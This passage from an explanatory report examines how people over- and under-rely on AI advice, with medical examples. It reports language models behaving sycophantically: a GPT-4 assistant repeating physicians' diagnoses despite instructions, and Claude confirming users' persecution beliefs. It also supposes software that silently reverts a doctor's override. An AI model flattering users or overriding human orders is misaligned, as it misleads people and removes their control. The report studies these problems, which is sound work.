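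Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which ran aground off Nantucket in 1995. The cable to its satellite navigation antenna had come loose, and the equipment had switched to estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading. The crew relied on that estimate for more than a day while the ship drifted about 17 miles off course. Lee and See illustrate disuse with paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers. They add that reliance is often a matter of degree, so "use" and "disuse" simplify what people do. The doctor, for example, might accept the recommended drug but halve the dose.

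Over-reliance clearly takes away some of a person's autonomy. A doctor who adopts the system's figure for a dose she could have judged herself has given away that decision. Under-reliance can also reduce autonomy, though this is less obvious because a doctor who ignores the system is making up her own mind. She wants to give the patient the right dose, and if she rejects good advice because of a fault that engineers fixed a year ago, she loses help she would have wanted had she known about the fix.

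Neither argument applies to someone who knows the facts and chooses how much to rely on the system. A doctor may work out doses by hand to stay in practice, or leave routine doses to the system because she has seen its record. Prunkl's account of delegation implies that such a choice, if voluntary and informed, needn't reduce her autonomy. When people do misjudge how much to rely on a system, over-reliance seems worse for autonomy, because a person who under-relies still makes the decision herself. But patients have no reason to prefer under-reliance, since a wrong dose harms them just as much either way.

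### Measuring both errors

How often a person agrees with an AI is an imperfect measure of reliance, because the two may have reached the same answer independently. If a doctor had already settled on 5 milligrams and the system also recommends 5, her agreement doesn't show whether she relied on it. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that count only cases where the person's initial answer differs from the AI's advice. These measures require the person to answer first, then see the advice, and then give a final answer. Of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 had this kind of step-by-step design.

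**Relative AI reliance** = cases where the person was wrong, the AI was right and the person switched to the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right

**Relative self-reliance** = cases where the person was right, the AI was wrong and the person held to the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong

Suppose the doctor and the system both judge 100 difficult cases:

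| Doctor's first answer | System's advice | Cases | What the doctor does | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 55 | Keeps her answer | 55 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | Stays wrong | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | Switches in 24 | 24 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Holds in 4 | 4 |

Her relative AI reliance is 24 ÷ 30 = 0.8, and her relative self-reliance is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4. Alone, she would have got 65 cases right. The system gets 85 right, and the two together get 83. In the 10 cases where she was right and the system was wrong, she gave up her correct judgement 6 times. A hospital that looks only at accuracy may miss this problem, because it will see a gain of 18 cases.

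The doctor and the system disagreed in 40 cases. She sided with the system in 30 of them, and the system was right in 30, so she relied on it exactly as often as it was right. But they weren't the same 30 cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates a person's overall level of reliance from their ability to tell when the AI will do better than they will. In Lee and See's terms, the doctor's trust is well calibrated but has weak resolution.

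Her resolution is weaker than 83 correct answers might suggest. If she had picked at random which 30 disagreements to concede, the team would have got 80 cases right on average, so her choices added only 3. If she had conceded all 40, the team would have got 85. To beat the system, she would have to keep her own answer in at least 7 of the 10 cases where she was right, while still conceding 24 of the other 30. Telling her to keep her own answer more often wouldn't achieve that unless she also got better at picking the cases.

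Published rates of over-reliance depend heavily on the definition. An older approach counts every acceptance of wrong advice, including the 5 cases where the doctor was wrong anyway. By that count, she over-relied in 11 of 15 cases (73%) and under-relied in 6 of 85 (7%). Schemmer and colleagues' definition gives 60% and 20% for the same behaviour. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the studies they reviewed took the older approach and ten the newer, so comparing percentages across these studies is risky.

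### Quiz teams and programmers

The quiz tournaments that Gor and colleagues ran offer some of the best recent evidence, because the same people made two kinds of decision about the same AI agents. They made 1,440 decisions about whether to use an agent's suggestion (adoption) and 387 about whether to mute an agent or let it answer for the team (delegation).

Teams were mostly good at adopting AI answers. Their own first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Always picking the better of the two agents' answers would have given them only 77.6%. When the players had no answer or weren't confident in theirs, they adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was right in about three-quarters of those cases. Teams also got better at choosing between agents that disagreed, picking the right one 27.1% of the time at first and 75.0% by the end.

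Delegation was harder, and only 9% of decisions to mute an agent came at the best moment. Most came too late, but 18% came too early, by an average of almost ten questions in a round of twenty. Teams more often trusted agents for too long when they hadn't yet seen the answers, but when they could read an answer, they more often passed up a correct suggestion than let a wrong one mislead them. A person who is sceptical about each recommendation may therefore still be slow to switch off a system that has stopped working well.

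Programmers decide every day whether to delegate work to an AI. Claude Code, a software agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs code on a user's computer. At the time of Anthropic's February 2026 study, its default settings required the user to approve each action. According to The Decoder, the study found that new users let the agent proceed without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions. An unofficial summary on jc-aiwiki puts the figure at more than 40% for users with at least 750 sessions, and reports that interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%.

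The two trends are compatible, because a user who approves every step has little need to interrupt the agent, while one who lets it run has to stop it when it goes wrong. Experienced users seem to have moved from approving actions to supervising them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) attributes the shift to trust building up steadily, but notes that some users may just have been changing the default settings to suit their preferences. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been keener on the product from the start. The figures don't show whether the agent was right when users interrupted it, so we can't tell from them whether experience made anyone's reliance more appropriate.

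Later figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) look more worrying. Users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the requests. Anthropic infers that many users approve requests by reflex, which would fit what is known about approval fatigue. It published the figures to explain why an automated check would replace most of the requests, so it had a reason to stress how little they achieved.

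A high approval rate is also to be expected if most requests are harmless. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous. A user who refuses 30 may have caught all 10 dangerous ones or none of them. More tellingly, users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, 13 times the rate for single actions. People evidently do push back when they care about a question and can understand it. But a user may reject a plan because she wants something different, without seeing any danger in it.

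### Which error is more common?

Within a year, Anthropic has argued both that people rely on AI too little and that they rely on it too much. In February it wrote that the freedom users give its models "lags behind what they can handle". In August it wrote that users approve actions without reading them. Both could be true if people approve small actions without checking them but withhold large tasks from the models.

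The February claim has weaker support, though. It rests partly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, that the model Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. A developer who won't leave an agent alone with such a task isn't obviously relying on it too little. Anthropic itself notes that METR measured how difficult the tasks were, not how long the model runs.

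Experiments also disagree about whether people rely on AI too much or too little. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants who saw wrong advice without an explanation overrode it only 40% of the time, which suggests a lot of over-reliance. In *Knowing about knowing*, an experiment with 249 people, those who overestimated their own performance tended to rely on the AI too little. A 2001 US Army report, *A Framework of Automation Use* by Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, had already noted that operators often make both mistakes.

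Part of the dispute comes from the difference between counts and rates. The doctor with 100 cases over-relied 6 times and under-relied 6 times, but her rates were 60% and 20%, because the system was rarely wrong when she was right. As an AI improves, people have fewer chances to over-rely on it, so a high rate of over-reliance may account for only a handful of mistakes.

Results also depend on who takes part. In the quiz tournaments, strong teams tended to under-rely on their agents and weak teams to over-rely. Yet 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used novices, who have less knowledge to compare with the AI's. Thirteen of the experiments measured over-reliance and only eight measured under-reliance. Over-reliance is therefore better documented, but it isn't necessarily the more common error among experienced doctors or engineers. For skilled people who are sure of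 themselves, under-reliance may well be the bigger problem.

### Comparing reliance with reliability

To detect over-reliance or under-reliance, an organisation has to compare what a person does with how reliable the person and the system each are on that type of case. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Kazuo Okamura and Seiji Yamada, 2020) presents a method based on this comparison. It infers over-trust when a person keeps relying on the system although they would be more likely to succeed themselves, and under-trust when they keep doing the work by hand although the system would be more likely to succeed. The method needs no questionnaire because it monitors only the person's choices.

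An experiment with 116 people tested whether simple cues could improve trust calibration. Participants inspected roads for potholes in an online drone simulator, using either the drone's automatic inspection or their own eyes. The automatic inspection's reliability changed with the weather. When a participant's choices indicated poor calibration, the simulator displayed a cue to prompt them to think again. The cues significantly improved calibration among people who were over-trusting the drone.

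On the ward, the method would use the hospital's figures for 1,000 patients. For patients with changing kidney function, the system is right 77% of the time and the doctor 85%. If she accepts its dose for one such patient after another, the software should prompt her to work out the next dose herself. For stable patients, the system is right 97% of the time and the doctor 90%. If she keeps overruling it for these patients, the software should show her the system's record. A single surprising choice is weak evidence that she relies on the system too much or too little, since she may know something about that patient that it doesn't.

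Hospitals will often lack reliable figures for the accuracy of the AI and the doctor. Suppose the AI has been right for all 10 patients it has seen with a rare condition. At the usual 95% level of confidence, its true accuracy could still be as low as 74%. With 100 correct answers out of 100, the lower limit would be 97%, but a hospital may not see 100 patients with a rare condition in a decade. The doctor's own accuracy has to be measured without the AI, and it may change as she uses the AI. In the drone simulator, by contrast, the researchers controlled the weather, so they knew when the drone would do badly.

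Some researchers look for signs of over-reliance that can be detected without knowing the right answer. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) links patterns of copying, pasting and scrolling to high or low over-reliance. Such signs are easy to collect, but somebody who pastes in an answer may have checked it or known it already, so the signs are more useful for choosing which work to examine than for judging individuals.

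### Confidence, track records and warnings

A system can help people rely on it selectively by stating how confident it is in each answer. This works only if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about nine in ten answers marked "90%" are right. In one quiz question, players had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other answered nitrogen, correctly, with 87%. When teams used the agents' confidence scores to choose an answer, they were right only 52.3% of the time, compared with 92.4% when they used their own knowledge. Different developers had built the agents, and their scores weren't comparable.

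Accurate confidence scores aren't enough either, because the person has to compare them with her own chances of being right. If the system is 80% sure of a dose and the doctor is right 85% of the time in such cases, she should generally keep her own answer. But if she only believes she is right 85% of the time and the true figure is 70%, she will wrongly keep her own answer even though the system's score is accurate. Raees and Papangelis list displaying an AI's uncertainty among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance, and this may be one reason why.

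A track record shows people how often the system has been right. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* re-analyzes an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews with an AI's help. People who learned the AI's accuracy were better at telling where it would outperform them than people who saw a heatmap explaining its prediction. For the dosing system, an overall figure of 95% would be true but misleading, because it hides the 77% for patients with changing kidney function. Gor and colleagues recommend showing people, subject by subject, where an AI has succeeded and failed as they work with it. Someone has to collect the outcomes and choose the categories for such a record, and a system update can make all of it obsolete.

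General warnings that an AI makes mistakes are much easier to provide, but they tend to reduce appropriate reliance as well as over-reliance. Suppose that after a warning, the doctor keeps her answer in 7 of the 10 cases where she was right, up from 4, but switches to the AI's answer in only 18 of the 30 cases where she was wrong, down from 24. Her over-reliance has halved, from 6 cases to 3, but the team now gets 80 cases right instead of 83. Measuring only over-reliance would make the warning look successful even though the team became less accurate.

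*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three interventions on people who used a language model's advice. One task was answering questions from the American law school admission test. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of such research, all three interventions reduced over-reliance in at least some settings but generally failed to make reliance more appropriate. In some conditions, people became more confident after relying on the model inappropriately.

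Warnings may work better if they go only to the people who need them. In *Knowing about knowing*, a tutorial showed participants that the AI could be wrong. Participants who had overestimated themselves then judged their own ability more accurately and relied on the AI more appropriately. But the tutorial may have made reliance worse among those who had underestimated themselves. Okamura and Yamada's cues are better targeted than a permanent disclaimer because they appear only when a person's behaviour suggests a problem.

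### When explanations help

An explanation can improve reliance by exposing a mistake. It can also make reliance worse, if people take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system knows what it is doing. Experiments have found both effects:

| What people saw | Use of correct advice | Resistance to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| A language model's explanation without sources | Rose | Fell |
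| Explanations that included similar examples | Rose | Fell |
| Explanations together with confidence scores | Fell | Rose |
| Explanations in ordinary language | Rose slightly | No clear change |

The first row comes from a large controlled experiment described in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. Explanations alone led people to rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People over-relied less when the answers cited sources or when a wrong explanation contained inconsistencies they could see.

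Explanations that used examples had similarly mixed effects in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024). People who saw examples switched to correct advice more often than people whose explanations only highlighted the features behind the AI's answer. But they also resisted wrong advice less often than people who got no explanation, plausibly by 1 to 25 percentage points. That range is wide, so the experiment establishes the direction of this effect much better than its size.

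The opposite happened in *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, in which 126 people classified images. Showing explanations alongside confidence scores made them better at keeping their own correct answers but less willing to adopt the AI's. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. People overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7% of cases) as without (40.0%), and the paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped them tell good advice from bad. They probably just followed the AI a little more, which helped because the AI was usually right.

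Most of these explanations reduced one error but increased the other. To reduce both, an explanation has to give people something they can check with no more effort than they are willing to make. "Recommended on the basis of weight and kidney function" would reassure the doctor but give her nothing to check. "Based on a weight of 82 kilograms, recorded in March last year" would let her see in a few seconds that the weight may be out of date. Sources and visible inconsistencies probably worked for the same reason. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the underlying evidence tended to trust the AI less, while those who used its explanations tended to trust it more. One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

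That remark points to a problem with offering evidence, since the people who most need to check may be the least inclined to. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes that the system adapt to the user, for example by giving supporting explanations only when the user's trust is low. A doctor who already trusts the system would then get fewer arguments in its favour. But the system would need a good running estimate of her trust, and it would be choosing which arguments she sees. Developers who care more about acceptance than accuracy could use the same technique to talk her out of justified doubts.

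## How does an AI's advice bias a person's judgement?

A person can trust a system as much as its accuracy warrants and still misjudge a case because of its advice. A doctor may know that a dosing system is right for 95% of her patients. But once she has seen "5 milligrams" on the screen, she notices the facts that support that dose, and a kidney result that would otherwise have worried her looks borderline. Better trust calibration wouldn't help, because she already knows how reliable the system is.

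In one aviation study, every pilot who got a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so. Yet in an interview, the same pilots insisted that they wouldn't shut down an engine because of such an alert, and would only reduce its power to idle.

Bias threatens a person's autonomy even though she makes the decision and it takes effect. She loses part of her own view of the evidence, usually without realising it.

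### Acting on wrong advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when a doctor orders the 10 milligrams a system recommends although the patient's chart indicates 5. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem, such as a dangerous interaction between two drugs, because the system didn't report it.

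The best-known measurement of commission errors with medical AI is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each image. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

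| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would miss the effect of experience. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow suggestions that overstated the danger.

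The drop may not be the same size in a real clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the system was simulated, and no hospital would keep one that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. The table also compares right suggestions with wrong ones, so part of the gap may come from the right suggestions helping.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares readings with and without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery of the brain. On scans where the AI had wrongly marked one, inexperienced readers called 63.3% of cases normal without AI and 23.3% with it. The share fell from 60.0% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers. Experience seems to have protected readers completely here but only partly in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, though this study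 had only three readers at each level of experience.

Language models give advice in fluent prose, with reasons, which may make a mistake harder to resist than a wrong number. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and his colleagues tested this in Pakistan in 2025 and reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 physicians six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their answers critically. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, were offered the original recommendations from ChatGPT (the GPT-4o model). The others were offered versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Consulting the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

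Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. Scores averaged 84.9% for physicians with the original advice and 73.3% for those with the flawed advice, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the original advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice.

These averages include three cases in which both groups got the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. Some of that gap comes from the first group getting good advice that the second group didn't. The trial had no group without AI, so we can't tell how much worse the second group did with flawed advice than it would have done with none.

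Evidence from a working clinic is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with those of physicians who didn't, and a statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison wouldn't reveal a physician who adopted a wrong diagnosis from the chatbot in one case out of fifty.

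### Missing what the system did not flag

Errors of omission are harder to study, because when a person overlooks something, the oversight alone doesn't show whether the AI influenced them. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by having ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read the same 60 mammograms twice. They read them first without AI, then six weeks later with a commercial system that marks suspicious areas. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers' median detection rate for those cancers was 71% without AI and 39% with it.

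The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes. On the missed cancers, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second with AI and 0.47 without. That difference, about one fixation every half minute, seems too small to explain why detection nearly halved. Many readers may have looked at the cancer and judged it harmless because the AI hadn't marked it. In research by Jessie Gommers and colleagues, described in AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, radiologists with AI also spent more time looking at the areas it flagged and less at the rest of the breast.

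Wrong marks did less harm than missing ones. In 14 cases where the AI marked something harmless, readers' median rate of correct decisions rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when they worked alone, but two did with AI. The AI had also marked areas on that image, but it gave them scores of 10% and 35% for suspicion of cancer, which may have been low enough to reassure the readers.

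Every reader used the AI in the second round, so something else that changed between rounds could have affected the results. The researchers also chose cases with many AI failures, which would be much rarer in a clinic. Still, the readers were experienced and had found most of the same cancers six weeks earlier. Readers can question a wrong mark, but a cancer the AI leaves unmarked looks like the rest of the image.

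### Anchoring on advice seen first

Anchoring occurs when the first figure or answer a person sees pulls their later judgement towards it. Suppose a doctor would choose 5 milligrams on her own, but an AI system recommends 10. She thinks 10 is too much and lowers it to 8. She can truthfully say she overruled the system, but the dose is still higher than she would have chosen on her own because she started from its figure.

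Advice can also shape how a person understands the problem. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) gave trainee teachers in China 12 classroom scenarios. In one, a student rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The misleading AI recommendation treated the silence as a lack of engagement and advised calling on students at random. A trainee who read that first might never ask whether the student was disengaged.

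For each scenario, participants chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. Yan counted an answer as correct only if both matched the choice of an expert panel. Half of the AI recommendations were misleading. One group saw the recommendation before answering. Another group answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. The analysis covered 148 people in these two groups.

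| | Saw the advice first | Decided first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the advice was misleading | 37.3% | 53.5% |
| Copied misleading advice completely | 46.8% | 25.8% |
| Correct when the advice was good | 66.2% | 65.2% |

When the advice was misleading, people who saw it before deciding also did worse than a group without AI, while people who decided first did about as well as that group. Yan cautions that the experiment can't isolate the cause. Thinking first may have helped, or people may have been reluctant to abandon an answer they had recorded.

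AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a less encouraging experiment, in which Filippo Pesapane and colleagues shifted 30% of an AI's mammogram ratings by one category and showed the ratings to six radiologists. The radiologists followed the wrong ratings in 36.1% of cases when they saw the AI's rating before deciding, and still changed to the wrong rating in 33.9% when they had already made their own reading.

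The two rates aren't fully comparable, because some of the readers who saw a wrong rating first would have made the same mistake alone. There were also only six readers. But the second rate shows that people who form an opinion first can still give it up. Perhaps the radiologists accepted a shift of one category as a fair difference of opinion because it was small, whereas Yan's trainees had to choose between distinct plans.

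### Confirmation and agreeable answers

People tend to look for evidence that fits what they already believe. An AI's advice can trigger this tendency, because a suggested diagnosis directs attention to the features that match it. Gaube and colleagues offer this as one explanation of their X-ray results. An AI can also confirm a belief the person already had. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes this risk for breast imaging but notes that direct evidence in that field is limited.

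How much the doctor should learn from agreement depends on whether the AI reached its answer independently. Suppose she thinks a patient has a blood clot, and she is right about such yes-or-no questions 80% of the time. If an independent system that is right 90% of the time agrees, the chance that she is right rises to about 97%:

(0.8 × 0.9) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 0.97

If the system only repeats what she typed into it, the chance is still 80%. The two replies may look identical on her screen.

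Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, found signs of an AI repeating physicians' answers back to them. They built a diagnostic assistant on GPT-4 and had some physicians paste in their own answers along with the case. They instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering those answers. In 48% of a sample of 29 such cases, the supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses. This happened in 3% of 29 matched cases where the model wasn't given a physician's answers.

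Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. A likely cause is that developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people often like to be told they are right. Automation bias moves a person's answer towards the system's. Sycophancy works in the opposite direction, so the system repeats the person's first impression and it looks to her like a second opinion.

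*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six models on 1,273 medical exam questions turned into consultations with simulated patients. Having an ordinary conversation instead of answering a single question changed a model's accuracy by at most 6 percentage points. But accuracy fell markedly in all six models when the simulated patient had a biased view of the illness. Users don't seem to mind when a model agrees with them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which people preferred sycophantic models to less sycophantic ones and trusted them more.

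*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of such effects in real use. Two of its authors work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The study used language models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead someone to a false picture of reality, a value judgement that isn't authentically theirs, or an action at odds with their values.

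Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer, though each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Sharma and colleagues note that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs.

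Sycophantic agreement was the main source of false beliefs, ahead of invented information. In some conversations, Claude emphatically confirmed users' suspicions that others were persecuting them. Users commonly sought out this agreement and built on it. Some users also sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of positive ratings than the baseline. The share of rated conversations with such potential also appeared to grow between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't establish why. Training on such ratings could teach a model to give more answers like these. Sharma and colleagues add that the ratings may instead reflect a lasting human wish to defer.

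Claude itself classified the conversations. More than 95% of its labels fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. Transcripts also rarely show what people did afterwards. The study covers consumers, not professional teams, and technical work had the lowest rates. The ratings are still a warning for employers. A hospital probably won't detect sycophancy by surveying its doctors' satisfaction with an assistant, because the doctors may like sycophantic answers.

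### Choosing from a list the AI has narrowed

A system can bias a decision without recommending anything, by leaving out options. Suppose the dosing software lists three blood thinners, and the doctor compares them carefully and picks the best. If a fourth drug would suit the patient better, comparing the three won't lead her to it. If the software omits the most suitable drug for 6% of patients, a doctor who always picks the best drug on the list will still choose the wrong one for those patients.

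She could type in another drug, but she would have to think of it first, and a list that looks complete discourages her from trying. The wording of the advice matters too. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* describes a study in which people agreed with an AI more often when it gave instructions than when it presented information neutrally.

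Designers can also use a list to widen the choice. The assistant in Everett and colleagues' trial offered five diagnoses and seven next steps, while the physicians had to give only three of each. The physicians scored better with the assistant than without it, though the trial can't show whether the longer lists were the reason. A hospital could check whether its own lists narrow decisions by comparing how often doctors order something unlisted when they see the list and when they treat similar patients without it.

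### Why more reviewers may not help

Organisations often deal with human error by adding reviewers. If three people each miss 10% of wrong orders, and their mistakes are independent, only one wrong order in 1,000 will get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

Now suppose all three reviewers see and believe the same AI assessment, which wrongly labels 80 of the 1,000 orders as safe. Each reviewer also misses 20 of the other 920 through independent slips. Each still misses 100 of the 1,000, or 10%, so their individual records look the same as before. But the number of wrong orders that get past all three rises from one to about 80.

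Real reviewers won't all follow every wrong assessment, so the true figure would be somewhere in between. Statisticians call such shared mistakes correlated errors, and even a modest correlation removes much of the benefit of extra reviewers. In aviation research, teams did no better than people working alone at responding to problems the automation had missed. Sycophancy can also make a second opinion less independent, because an AI that reads the first doctor's diagnosis in the notes may repeat it to the second doctor.

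### Finding the bias

A person can't reliably report her own bias, because to her it feels like weighing the evidence. Researchers can detect it by comparing her answers before and after she sees the advice, which is also how they measure reliance. If she first chose a dose of 5 milligrams, saw the AI recommend 10 and then ordered 8, they can see that she moved 3 milligrams toward the advice. They can't tell from those answers whether the change was a mistake, because she may have learned something from the advice.

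To test for bias by planting wrong advice, the hospital should include omissions as well as false recommendations, using past cases in which the system fails to flag a real problem. The readers in Taib and colleagues' study coped fairly well with wrong marks but badly with missing ones, so a test that used only wrong marks would have overestimated their performance.

The hospital can also randomize whether doctors see the system's dose before or after committing to their own. Suppose their final dose agrees with the system's in 92% of cases when they see its dose first, and in 80% when they commit to their own first. The cases are otherwise alike, so the 12-point difference comes from the order. The hospital would need roughly 130 cases in each order to detect a difference of that size reliably. As with any measure of reliance, it should count agreement with right and wrong advice separately.

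### Reducing it

Having people decide before they see the AI's advice is the obvious remedy for anchoring, and it helped Yan's trainees a good deal when the advice was misleading. It can lower accuracy when the advice is good. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85% and those who answered first averaged 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher. The AI alone averaged 87%, so physicians who kept their own answers were sometimes passing up better ones. The case for deciding first is therefore strongest where the system often fails or where people need to maintain their own skill.

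A doctor who writes down her answer before seeing a language model's advice protects herself from its influence, but if she then shows the model her answer, she may bias its reply. Everett and colleagues instructed the model to ignore the physician's answers, but this didn't work. It is safer for the software to save her answer but hide it from the model until the model has produced its own.

Having people decide before they see the AI's advice is one of several cognitive forcing functions, features that interrupt quick acceptance and make people think. Others delay the advice or show it only on request. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that such features reduced over-reliance compared with simply adding explanations. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.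 If a hospital lets its staff choose their own settings, they will probably turn off the most effective features first.

Warnings about particular cases may be easier to accept. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations for six cases, again planting errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light based on the average judgement of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

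The trial tested the cues together, so it can't show which of them worked. It also doesn't show whether the physicians judged the cases better themselves or just deferred to the traffic light instead of ChatGPT. If the other models share ChatGPT's mistake, the light will be green even though the advice is wrong.

A more natural remedy for confirmation bias is to ask for alternatives and counter-arguments. Instead of "Is 5 milligrams right?", the doctor could ask what would make 5 milligrams dangerous for this patient, then check the chart for those things. Everett and colleagues' assistant was designed to list where it and the physician disagreed and to criticise both views. It left this comparison out in 10% of the cases where the physician answered first, so a hospital can't assume that prompting an assistant for criticism will always produce it.

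When Pesapane and colleagues added heatmaps of the image areas behind the AI's rating, radiologists followed wrong ratings about half as often, roughly 17% to 18% of the time. The heatmaps always came in the last round, though, so practice may have contributed. Dratsch, quoted by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), also suggests making people feel accountable for their own decisions. This could backfire in a hospital where doctors get less blame for errors made by following the AI than for errors made by overriding it.

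Correlated errors are a reason to include a reviewer who hasn't seen the AI's output. If the hospital in the earlier example replaced one of its three reviewers with someone who works without AI and independently misses 10% of errors, about 8 wrong orders in 1,000 would get through instead of 80. The gain will be smaller if the cases the AI gets wrong are also hard for people. An unaided review may also take longer, so a hospital might keep it for orders where a mistake could kill.

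## What if the person decides but cannot make the AI comply?

A doctor can work out a dose for herself, with enough time and without being swayed by the system's figure, and the patient can still get a different dose. Between her decision and the patient, five things have to go right:

1. She has to have the authority to decide. If hospital rules let only a pharmacist change an order, she can object to a dose but not correct it. (A legal right to override the system would help only with this.)
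2. A control has to exist where she can reach it. A stop button is no use to her if it is on a computer two floors down.
3. She has to state what she wants precisely enough. "Keep the dose low" could mean lower than yesterday's dose or at the bottom of the standard range.
4. The system has to follow the order. Software might accept her 5 milligrams and then restore its own 10 the next time it updates the chart.
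5. The order has to take effect before the action is complete. Cancelling a tablet does nothing once the patient has swallowed it.

A veto window limits the doctor's time to decide, but an order can also take effect too late because the system responds slowly. If a pump takes 40 seconds to stop after a command and 30 seconds to deliver a dose, nobody can stop a dose once it has started, however fast they react.

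### Oversight without control

In everyday use, "human oversight" covers both watching a system and stopping it. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, separate oversight from control. For them, control is operational and is used before or during the system's work to prevent failures. Oversight happens afterwards or belongs to policy and governance, and is used to detect failures, correct them or give people reasons to avoid future ones. They call watching a running system "active oversight", but add that oversight can prevent a failure only if the person also has some means of control.

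A nurse watching an insulin pump has oversight as long as she can see its readings. If the stop button is broken, she can still see the patient's blood sugar fall but can't do anything about it through the pump. Manheim and Homewood also warn that some designers put a person into an automated process only to meet a formal requirement, without building the process to act on that person's judgement if they disagree.

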